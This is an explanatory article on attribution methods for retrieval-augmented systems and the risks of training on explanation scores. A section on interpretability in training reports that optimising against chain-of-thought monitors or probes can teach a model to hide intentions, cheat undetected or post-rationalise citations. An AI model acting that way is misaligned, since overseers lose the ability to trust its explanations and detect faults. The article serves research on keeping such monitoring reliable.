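# Training retrieval-augmented systems on explanations of their own behaviour, and the risk of optimising for explanation scores

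## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and how is its behaviour explained?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in two stages. A search component finds passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers can update or correct the system's source material by changing the documents, without retraining the model. RAG does not show which passages, if any, the answer depended on, but attribution methods can estimate this. Developers can use the estimates to inspect a system, for instance to find the passage behind a wrong answer, or to train it, by turning them into labels for the search component or rewards for the language model. Unlike inspection, training carries the risk that the explanation score will rise without the system using its sources any better or its explanations becoming more accurate.

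### From question to answer

Take the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The component that selects passages for it is the retriever. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and a design that most later systems follow in outline. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk z into a vector d(z), a list of numbers, and another turned the question x into a vector q(x). The inner product of the two vectors is the chunk's score, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities:

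p(z | x) = exp(d(z) · q(x)) / Σ exp(d(z′) · q(x)), summing over all chunks z′

The retriever passes on the few chunks with the highest scores. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders them.

Ordinary software then builds a prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical layout, with an instruction to answer from the retrieved documents, then the passages numbered from most to least relevant, and the question at the end. The generator, which older papers call the reader, is the language model that continues this text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and much of what follows is about how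 that probability changes.

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the passages in one prompt. In one version of their system they ran the generator once per passage and weighted the results by the retriever's probabilities:

p(answer | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(answer | x, z), summing over the retrieved chunks z

The retriever and generator can be trained together using only questions and their correct answers. Each training step raises the retrieval score of any passage that gives the correct answer a higher probability than the weighted average across passages, so nobody has to label the right passage.

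The generator also stores facts in its own weights, known as its parametric memory. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A passage's presence in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from it, and a high rank from the retriever is not much better evidence. Randl and colleagues compared the retriever's ranking of passages with a ranking by contribution to the generator's answer, across two retrievers, three generators and three datasets. In 16% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the combination, the retriever's top passage was not among the three that contributed most to the answer.

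### Four ways of computing an attribution

An attribution score is a number that estimates how much one passage or token contributed to an output. The simplest to collect come from attention. Nearly all current language models contain many units called attention heads, which control how much information passes from each earlier token to the one under construction. A head's weights over the earlier tokens add up to one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, scored each source by averaging the weights on its tokens and then adding up over every head and layer:

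attention score of source i = Σ over layers and heads of (average weight on the tokens of i)

The model computes these attention weights anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But a weight measures how much an attention head drew from a position, and later layers may discard that information. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the attention score performed almost as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

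Gradients measure sensitivity. If eᵢ stands for the vectors that represent source i inside the model, a common score is the size of the derivative

‖ ∂ log p(answer) / ∂eᵢ ‖₁

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute values. The trouble is that a derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a small example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the whole reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline input x′ and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

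IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. It also needs a baseline, and no obvious "empty" text exists. Randl and colleagues tried four baselines on their retrievers. Replacing every word with the model's unknown-word symbol worked better than replacing it with padding, scoring 0.73 against 0.67 on one retriever in a faithfulness test that runs from 0 to 1. The theory has also needed correction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original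 claims that only this method has its properties.

Ablation removes a passage and measures the change in the output. Write N for the full set of passages and v(S) for the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the passages in S. The wording of the answer has to stay fixed: the generator writes it once from the full set, and each later run only measures how probable that same text would have been. The leave-one-out score is the fall when one passage goes:

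LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Many researchers use the log-probability instead of the probability. Scoring each passage takes one extra run of the model. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that need less computation. One is to use a smaller model as a stand-in, but the smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match those of the model under study.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. It adds the passages one at a time, records how much each raises the probability on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Equivalently, with n passages,

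φᵢ = Σ over all S that exclude i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the Shapley value to retrieved documents and explains that it is the only scoring rule that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the total value; documents that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores; a document that never changes the value gets zero; and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. Computing the scores exactly takes a run for every subset of documents, which means 64 runs for six passages and 1,024 for ten. Randl and colleagues therefore estimated the values from a sample of at most ten runs per passage.

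### When two passages hold the same answer

Suppose the retriever returns three passages, A, B and C, for the question about Germany. A and B each state that Berlin is the capital. C describes the city's nightlife and does not affect the answer. The generator gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.8 if the prompt includes A, B or both, and 0.2 if it includes neither.

Removing A leaves the probability at 0.8 because B also carries the answer, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. C, which is useless, also scores 0, so this measure cannot distinguish it from the two passages that carry the answer.

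The Shapley calculation runs through the six orders in which the passages could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Rise due to A | Rise due to B | Rise due to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The values add up to 0.6, the full difference between 0.2 and 0.8. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) likewise points out that if two copyright owners hold nearly identical data, leave-one-out scores would give neither of them a royalty. Partial overlap also distorts the scores. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which three cooperating AI agents had reference contributions of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and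 0.

A surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one, is a compromise between removing each passage once and testing every possible subset. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random subsets of the context and records the log-odds of the original answer each time, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on a few sources, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

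*AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out scores. This is right only when the sources' effects are additive, which they are not in the Berlin example. Fitted to all eight subsets without the penalty, the formula gives A and B a weight of about 1.39 each and C a weight of 0, so it splits the credit much as the Shapley value does. But because a linear formula cannot represent the fact that either A or B is enough, it predicts a probability of 0.33 with neither A nor B, 0.67 with one and 0.89 with both, while the true figures are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

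Duplicated evidence is common enough for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *One Fact, Many Places* that, for 19.5% of test questions from one long-document benchmark, a second copy of a required fact appeared outside the location the annotators had marked. Of the answers that four models got right with a copy in view, between 41% and 56% stayed correct when the researchers masked the marked location but became wrong when they masked every copy. ContextCite divided the credit on these inputs, so the marked block received about a third of what it would have received for a fact without copies.

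None of this shows which copy the generator used. Because v is the same for A as for B, their Shapley values must be equal, even if the generator used only A when both were present. Yuan and colleagues describe the same limit for masking. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) also distinguish between contributing to an answer and being its origin. They replaced a fact in the passages with a false one and asked the question again; if the generator repeated the original fact, it had answered from memory. Leave-one-out scores separated those answers from the others only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

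### Citations that the generator writes

All these scores come from calculations performed on the generator. A citation marker is part of the answer, and the generator produces it in the same way as any other token. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, a standard RAG system gives no references until its developers add a way to produce them, such as an instruction in the prompt or further training. A generator can also write its own ranking of the passages. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) considers, alongside computed scores, a prompt that asks the model to answer and then list the passages in order of usefulness. This list is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation behind the answer.

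Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two aims in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the statement, and a contributive attribution points to a source that influenced the model in producing it. They had training data in mind for the contributive kind, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to passages in the prompt. Evaluators normally judge written citations by whether the source supports the statement, while ablation scores are meant to measure the source's influence on the model. A reader who sees a bracketed number after a sentence will probably assume that the source did both.

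### Faithful, supported, plausible, correct

Four properties are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if it is true. A passage supports a statement if it provides evidence for it, whether or not the model used the passage. An explanation or citation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible if people find it convincing. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean support, while *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Leaving support out of the definition of faithfulness keeps the properties distinct.

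The Berlin question, which is also Wallat and colleagues' own example, shows how they separate:

| What happened | Answer correct | Passage supports it | Citation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator took "Berlin" from A and cited A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The generator produced "Berlin" from memory and cited A | Yes | Yes | No |
| The generator took "Bonn" from a passage with a false claim and cited it | No | Yes | Yes |
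| The generator misread a history of West Germany, answered "Bonn" and cited it | No | No | Yes |

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a generator answers from memory but cites passage A. The answer and citation are word for word the same as if the generator had relied on A, so the text alone cannot show which happened. Abbas and colleagues tested a checker, a model that judges whether a passage supports a statement, on six generators. For all six, it did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

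People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models.

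### The training tools

An explanation score is any numerical grade of an explanation or citation that could serve as a training target. To train on one, a developer has to convert it into a loss to minimise or a reward to maximise. Developers mostly do this with four standard tools.

A contrastive loss suits a retriever when the score sorts passages into good and bad. With s(x, z) for the retriever's score and z⁺ for the good passage, the loss for one question is

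L = −log [ exp(s(x, z⁺)) / ( exp(s(x, z⁺)) + Σ exp(s(x, z⁻)) ) ], summing over the bad passages z⁻

The training loss falls as the good passage's score rises relative to the scores of the bad ones. Wrong labels directly worsen the ranking. For example, if passage A is labelled good and passage B bad, training pushes B down the ranking even though B states the answer.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the degrees between good and bad. It compares two sets of probabilities over the same passages, a target Q built from attribution scores and the retriever's own P:

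KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(z) log( Q(z) / P(z) )

The divergence is zero when the retriever's distribution matches the target. The Shapley values for A, B and C, scaled to add up to one, give the target (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the retriever's distribution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the divergence is about 0.37, and lowering it would mainly raise B's score. A softmax would turn the leave-one-out scores into a third each, and a retriever trained on them would learn to score the nightlife passage as highly as the two that answer the question.

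Preference optimisation trains the generator on pairs of answers to one question, a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. An explanation score can decide which is which. In the common form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Lowering the loss makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

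Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that needs only a reward for each answer. The generator writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer i = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with limits on the size of each step. Suppose the reward is a support reward, the share of an answer's statements that a checker finds supported, and four answers get 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm uses only these numbers, so an answer from memory with a well-chosen citation gets as much reward as one that the generator took from the passage. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every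 advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

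## What changes when an explanation is used for training?

An attribution score cannot change the system it describes if people only read it. Randl and colleagues designed the scores in their framework, RAG-E, to be read. RAG-E audits a retriever and a generator together and measures how far the two agree on which passages matter. But Randl and colleagues also suggest that developers could train on this measure, which makes RAG-E a convenient example for examining what training would change.

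### An audit of retrieval and generation

RAG-E explains the retriever with integrated gradients, which divide each passage's retrieval score among the words of the question and, separately, among the words of the passage. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the most influential words for one retriever and about half for the other. Although both retrievers compare vectors, in practice they work much like keyword search.

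For the generator, RAG-E hides different combinations of passages, records the token probabilities each time, and fits a linear model to these records to estimate Shapley values. The fit is unstable when there are few records, so the researchers choose the combinations in complementary pairs (if one run contains only passages 1 and 4, another contains all the rest). They then refit the model 200 times on different samples of the records and average the results, which takes no further runs of the generator. In the resulting scores, a few passages contributed heavily and the rest very little.

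The generators often did not follow the retriever's ranking. They neglected its top passage in 16% to 77.5% of queries. With ten passages in the prompt, the passage that contributed most to the answer was ranked below third in 15% to 83% of queries. Both of the lowest figures came from the same pairing of retriever and generator on QAMPARI, a set of questions with several answers spread over different passages. Both of the highest came from Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, which asks about facts in Wikidata. These figures do not show whether the retriever or the generator was at fault, since a generator should skip a top passage that is irrelevant.

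To put the agreement into one number, Randl and colleagues define the Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator, or WARG. Write r for a passage's retrieval score and g for its share of the total positive contribution to the answer. With n passages, a passage counts as used if g is greater than 1.5/n, that is, one and a half times an equal share. If h passages count as used, then

WARG = ( mean r of the used passages − mean r of the unused ) / ( mean r of the h highest-scoring passages − mean r of the others )

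with anything outside the range from −1 to 1 cut off at the limit. The denominator is the largest value that the numerator can take, so WARG is 1 when the generator used exactly the passages that the retriever scored highest.

WARG did well as a diagnostic. In one test, the researchers gave passages lower retrieval scores the later they appeared in the prompt. When five retrieved passages came before five random ones, average WARG was between 0.40 and 0.76, depending on the models and dataset. When the random passages came first, it was between −0.15 and −0.49. Ordinary correlation coefficients separated the two arrangements less clearly.

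High WARG scores were also associated with correct answers. Among answers that contained a correct label, high scores outnumbered low ones by more than two to one on PopQA and more than four to one on QAMPARI, and a chi-square test found the association significant on both (p < 10⁻⁴ and p < 10⁻⁸). Randl and colleagues attribute this to good retrieval. When the relevant passages come first, the generator has the information it needs to answer correctly, and the rankings agree. If so, agreement does not cause correctness, and raising WARG without improving retrieval would not necessarily produce more correct answers. They warn users not to treat a high score as evidence that an answer is true.

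### One score, several ways to raise it

Randl and colleagues propose WARG as a signal for query rewriting or for reinforcement learning. Suppose a retriever returns four passages for the question about Germany's capital, with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first is an article from 1985 that gives Bonn as the capital, and only the third mentions Berlin. The generator relies entirely on the third passage and answers "Berlin". The used passage has a score of 0.2 and the others average 0.267, while the denominator is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so

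WARG = (0.2 − 0.267) / 0.2 ≈ −0.33

If the generator switches to the first passage and answers "Bonn", the numerator becomes 0.4 − 0.2 and WARG is 1. The formula contains nothing about whether a passage is right. How the score can rise depends on what the developer allows to change:

| Use of the score | What can change | How WARG could go from −0.33 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Nothing | It cannot |
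| Rewriting the query | The query | A new wording gives the third passage the highest retrieval score |
| Training the retriever on labels from a frozen generator | The retriever's parameters | The retriever learns to score the third passage highest |
| Training the generator | The generator's parameters | The generator relies on the first passage and answers "Bonn" |

A developer would probably combine WARG with a reward for correct answers. Suppose the total reward is λ × WARG, plus 1 if the answer is correct. A generator that relies on the third passage then gets 1 − λ/3 and one that relies on the first gets λ, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward once λ exceeds 0.75. But the highest reward, 1 + λ, goes to a generator that answers "Berlin" from memory while its probability for that answer depends mainly on the presence of the first passage, which does not mention Berlin. Its explanation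 would be misleading despite the correct answer and perfect WARG score.

The table orders the uses of an explanation score by how much pressure they put on the explained model, starting with none. Inspection comes first because computing a score does not change the model, although inspection still involves some selection. If developers fix only the faults that the score reveals, the remaining faults will be the ones it misses.

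### Changing the query

*Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (Garouani and Mothe, 2026) uses attributions at query time and leaves the retriever unchanged. The method retrieves five documents and uses integrated gradients to measure how much each query word contributed to the documents' retrieval scores. A language model, Mistral 7B, then receives the query and the word scores and is told to keep the high-scoring words and clarify the low-scoring ones. The retriever runs once more on the rewritten query. For "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", the word "nuggets" scored 0.648, "chicken" 0.217 and every other word less than 0.02. The rewritten query was "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?"

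The metric nDCG@10 rates the top ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant documents near the top. With SPLADE, one of two retrievers in the study, it rose from 0.335 to 0.364 on a medical collection and from 0.677 to 0.696 on a scientific one, but fell from 0.341 to 0.337 on a financial one. When Mistral rewrote the queries without the word scores, results on all three collections were worse than with the original queries (0.298, 0.660 and 0.288), so the word scores did make a difference.

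The largest reported gain, 10% with the other retriever on the scientific collection, is doubtful. The nDCG values for the original queries there match their mean average precision values to three decimal places at all five cutoffs. This is probably a copying error that makes the baseline too low.

The prompt also overstates what the word scores measure. It describes a high score to Mistral as a contribution to retrieval effectiveness, but integrated gradients measure a word's contribution to the scores of the retrieved documents, whether or not those documents are relevant. If a word caused the retriever to return irrelevant documents, that word may have the highest score. Low-scoring words aren't necessarily safe to discard either. When Garouani and Mothe kept only the words with above-average scores, nDCG@10 on the medical collection fell from 0.335 to 0.228.

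Because no parameter changes, integrated gradients are as reliable on the new query as on the old one. The method also writes only one new query, so it never searches for wordings with a high attribution score. A system that wrote a hundred versions and kept the one with the highest WARG would tend to pick versions whose WARG was misleadingly high, even without any training.

### Labels from a frozen generator

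A developer can also compute attribution scores on the generator and use them to train the retriever. Attention distillation, which trains a retriever to rank passages as the generator's attention weights them, works this way if the generator is frozen, as does training on labels from ablation. The score is a function A(φ; x, Z, y) of the generator's parameters φ, the question x, the passages Z and the answer y. Training changes the retriever and therefore Z, but not φ, so the generator's attribution for any given question, set of passages and answer is the same after training as before.

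The retriever can still learn to exploit mistakes in the score. Some passages attract attention without informing the answer, and a retriever that searches millions of passages for high scores will find more of them than chance would. A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the measured score M be the true contribution Q plus an error e, where Q and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then the average true contribution of passages with a given score is

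E[Q | M = m] = m/2, measuring everything from its average

so passages that score 2 points above average contribute only 1 point more than average, and the other point is error. The attribution method has not become worse on any single passage. But the retriever now delivers passages that it learned to choose for their high scores, so the same method will overestimate their contributions.

### A reward on the model under explanation

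When developers train the generator on its own explanation score, φ changes too. Both the answer and the computation behind it can now respond to the score. How directly they respond depends on the training method. If the score is part of a differentiable loss, training follows its gradient back through the generator's internal activity, and any internal change that improves the score is a candidate, including one that leaves the answer untouched. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO treat the score as a fixed number. Their update is, in outline,

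change in φ ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

which contains no derivative of the score itself. This removes the shortest route to fooling the measurement. An answer that scores well by mistake still becomes more probable, and the generator's internal activity can still drift as its writing changes.

Rewards from ablation grade a generator on attributions of its own answers. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, took their reward from inside the model instead. Their system has a planner that clarifies the question, a selector that picks passages and a generator, all built on one frozen language model with a small set of trainable weights for each role. After each answer, the system measures the size of the output from selected attention heads, averaged over the answer's tokens. A small network, the critic, converts these sizes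 into a risk H between 0 and 1. All three roles receive the reward

R = α × F1 − λ × H

where F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer and α and λ are weights.

The critic learned from pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On pairs it had not seen, it scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These pairs come without retrieved passages, so H estimates how much an answer resembles a true statement. It does not directly measure whether the passages support the answer or whether the generator used them. Training on H still made answers better supported. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of unsupported claims in RAG answers, 21.24% of answers contained at least one such claim, against 31.98% for the best competing system, when both used Qwen3-8B. The gap was smaller on two other models, at 5.62 and 3.34 percentage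 points. Jia and colleagues deliberately kept RAGTruth's labels out of the critic's training, which makes the result more convincing. H could no longer serve as evidence of success once they trained on it, but the rate of unsupported answers remained a separate measurement.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) protected the measurement in a different way. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal activity). Its model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote long factual answers without retrieved passages. Probes, small classifiers that read internal activity, flagged claims that were probably false. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes graded the retractions and corrections. The grading probes were trained to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini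 2.5 Pro, with web search. With these probes, the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 with Gemini.

The grading probes did not read the activity of the model in training. The researchers passed its text through a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probes on the copy:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score of the frozen copy on text y

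The model in training could therefore raise the reward only by writing different text, not by reorganising its internal activity, although that text might still cause the probes to give wrong results. The frozen copy also scored the text for legibility and relevance, which reduced the reward for unnatural text.

Hallucinations fell by 58% overall, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model's own first drafts. Another 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led it to hallucinate less in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the errors that these insertions resolved. The original model, with the same probes and insertions but no training, achieved a reduction of about 31%, so much of the benefit came from monitoring at run time. The trained model made about as many checkable claims as before (63.4 per answer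 against 63.6), so it did not reduce hallucinations simply by saying less.

Prasad and colleagues then ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activity and found that they identified successful corrections and retractions about as well as on the frozen copy. The evidence is limited because Gemini also graded the final results, with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand, but an error that Gemini made consistently could have affected both the reward and the evaluation. They also say that the model may learn to evade the probes under further optimisation.

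Training on a score can make it less useful as a check, even if the measuring instrument still works. Before training, a probe that finds few false claims gives some evidence that the model makes few, because the model hasn't been trained to produce text that the probe passes. After training on that probe, the developer should expect a low count whether the model has stopped making false claims or now makes the kind that the probe misses. Only a measurement that isn't part of the reward can distinguish the two cases.

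### Should interpretability signals enter training at all?

The current argument began with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that another model could catch cheating by reading this reasoning, but that strong training pressure on it could teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this finding into a general rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output but never on the method that produced it, or on any technique for inspecting that method, because they rely on that technique to detect problems.

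The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the reasoning behind the rule in 2022, before the experiment, in a remark that Mowshowitz's post quotes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising visible bad reasoning favours both better reasoning and bad reasoning that is harder to see, and the developer cannot choose which of them training will find. Mowshowitz expects training to reach the honest solution first, because it is easier to find, and the deceptive one as pressure grows. He applies the same warning to indirect pressure, such as repairing a training environment whenever the monitor flags a problem. Baker and colleagues had already raised that possibility but had found no evidence of it.

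The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, takes a milder view. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats reading the chain of thought as one of several layers of defence. It recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

Tom McGrath makes the opposing case in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He argues that training on outputs alone gives developers too little control over what a model learns. A model trained on arithmetic solutions written in a pirate's voice gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools could let the developer see both lessons in the update and keep only the arithmetic. McGrath agrees that a model will learn to fool a probe if training sends gradients straight through the probe, but says one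 modification, the frozen copy, withstood billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

McGrath also concedes that a tool used in training is compromised as an independent test. The proposed remedy is to train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another, using the fast ones for training and keeping the slow, thorough ones for a final test. Goodfire describes this and other remedies as hypothetical so far, and notes that techniques that share an assumption about how models represent information might fail together. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Features as Rewards* supports its position for one model and one task, where the desired behaviour was easy to learn because a model can correct a claim if it has the right information and retract it if it does not.

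*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) treats the dispute as a question about proxies in general. It tentatively favours more openness to training on proxies for good behaviour, while accepting that such training also partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour. This weakens the absolute form of the rule, since a reward on final outputs is usually a proxy too. But it does not resolve Mowshowitz's main concern, because a developer who trains on outputs can still check the model by looking inside it afterwards, unless they have also trained on every available way of looking inside.

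Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) makes the most useful distinction for retrieval-augmented systems. It accepts the objection for ordinary language models but argues that the danger depends on whether the reward updates the part under inspection. In Byrnes's account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. A belief that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate reward signal, which changes desires without directly rewriting the belief, so no learning signal directly corrupts the inspection. A retriever that learns from a frozen generator has the same structure, because the attributions describe the generator and training updates only the retriever. When a generator is trained on attributions of its own answers, training does update the part under inspection.

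Byrnes later added the qualification that if a plan that evades the detector happens to occur, reinforcement learning will still make it more frequent, even though no gradient created it. Similarly, if a retriever happens to select a misleading passage that scores highly, reinforcement learning will make that selection more frequent.

Goodfire's division between training tools and testing tools is harder to apply to attribution than it looks, because several of the standard methods use the same quantity, the answer's probability v(S). With n passages, a passage's leave-one-out score enters its Shapley value with a weight of 1/n. Training a generator to raise the first score will therefore raise the passage's Shapley value too, unless the other terms fall, so a higher Shapley value would be weak confirmation of the leave-one-out result. A better independent test would change what the passage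 states instead of removing it, as Abbas and colleagues did when they replaced a fact with a false one. A generator whose answer depends only on the passage being present could score well on both removal measures and still repeat the original fact after the passage is changed.

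## Can a generator's attention teach a retriever?

Training a retriever normally requires questions paired with passages that answer them, but few datasets include such pairs. A common shortcut is to count any passage that contains the answer as a good one, but this can select passages that don't answer the question. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) give the example of "where was Ada Lovelace born?", for which the shortcut accepts a sentence about her death in London because London is also the answer. They introduced attention distillation, which takes the labels from the generator's attention instead. It assumes that passages that receive more attention are more useful for answering the question.

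### From attention to a training target

Izacard and Grave's generator was Fusion-in-Decoder, built on T5, a language model with a separate encoder and decoder. The encoder processes each passage together with the question but apart from the other passages. The decoder then writes the answer while attending to all the encoded passages at once. Each attention head first computes a raw score for every input token, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. Let α(j, k, h) be the raw score of input token j in layer k and head h when the decoder produces the first token of the answer. A passage p receives the average

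G(p) = mean of α(j, k, h) over all tokens j in p, all layers k and all heads h

At that point the decoder has generated nothing, so G depends on the question and the passages but not on the correct answer. The procedure does not discard labels when the generator is about to answer wrongly.

Ranking all of Wikipedia by G would mean running the generator on every passage for every question. The retriever therefore learns to predict the ranking, using vectors computed in advance. A softmax over the retrieved passages turns the attention scores G into a target G̃ and the retriever's scores S into probabilities S̃. Training minimises KL(G̃ ‖ S̃).

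Take the question about Germany's capital again, with passages A and B stating that Berlin is the capital and C describing its nightlife. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Passage | Attention score G | Target G̃ | Retriever score S | Retriever probability S̃ | G̃ − S̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 | +0.24 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | +0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.42 | −0.33 |

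The loss is about 0.27. Gradient descent changes each retriever score in proportion to the last column, so the scores for A and B rise and the score for C falls. Attention can give weight to both passages that state the answer, which leave-one-out scores cannot do, but it may not divide the weight evenly.

Training runs in a cycle:

1. Train the generator on the current passages for each question.
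2. Compute G for those passages.
3. Train the retriever to match the resulting targets.
4. Retrieve new passages with the trained retriever and start again.

Each round trains a new generator from the original T5 and continues training the retriever from the previous round. The generator is frozen while it supplies labels, but those labels help select the passages that the next generator learns from.

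### What the first experiments found

Before training any retriever this way, Izacard and Grave checked whether attention picked out useful passages. With 100 passages from DPR, a retriever trained on labelled pairs, the generator answered 48.2% of questions exactly right. That fell to 42.9% with only DPR's top ten passages, but only to 46.8% with the ten that had received the most attention. The other 90 passages added only 1.4 points, which is good evidence that attention indicates which passages are useful, at least in this generator.

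The main experiments used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The results depended heavily on the first set of passages. The Natural Questions figures below compare two starting points, BERT (a language model with no training in retrieval) and BM25 (a standard formula based on shared words).

| Round | BERT start: answer in top 20 | BERT start: exact answers | BM25 start: answer in top 20 | BM25 start: exact answers |
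|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 9.8% | 59.3% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 32.2% | 16.9% | 76.4% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 28.6% | 80.4% | 47.9% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 39.3% | 80.0% | 46.2% |

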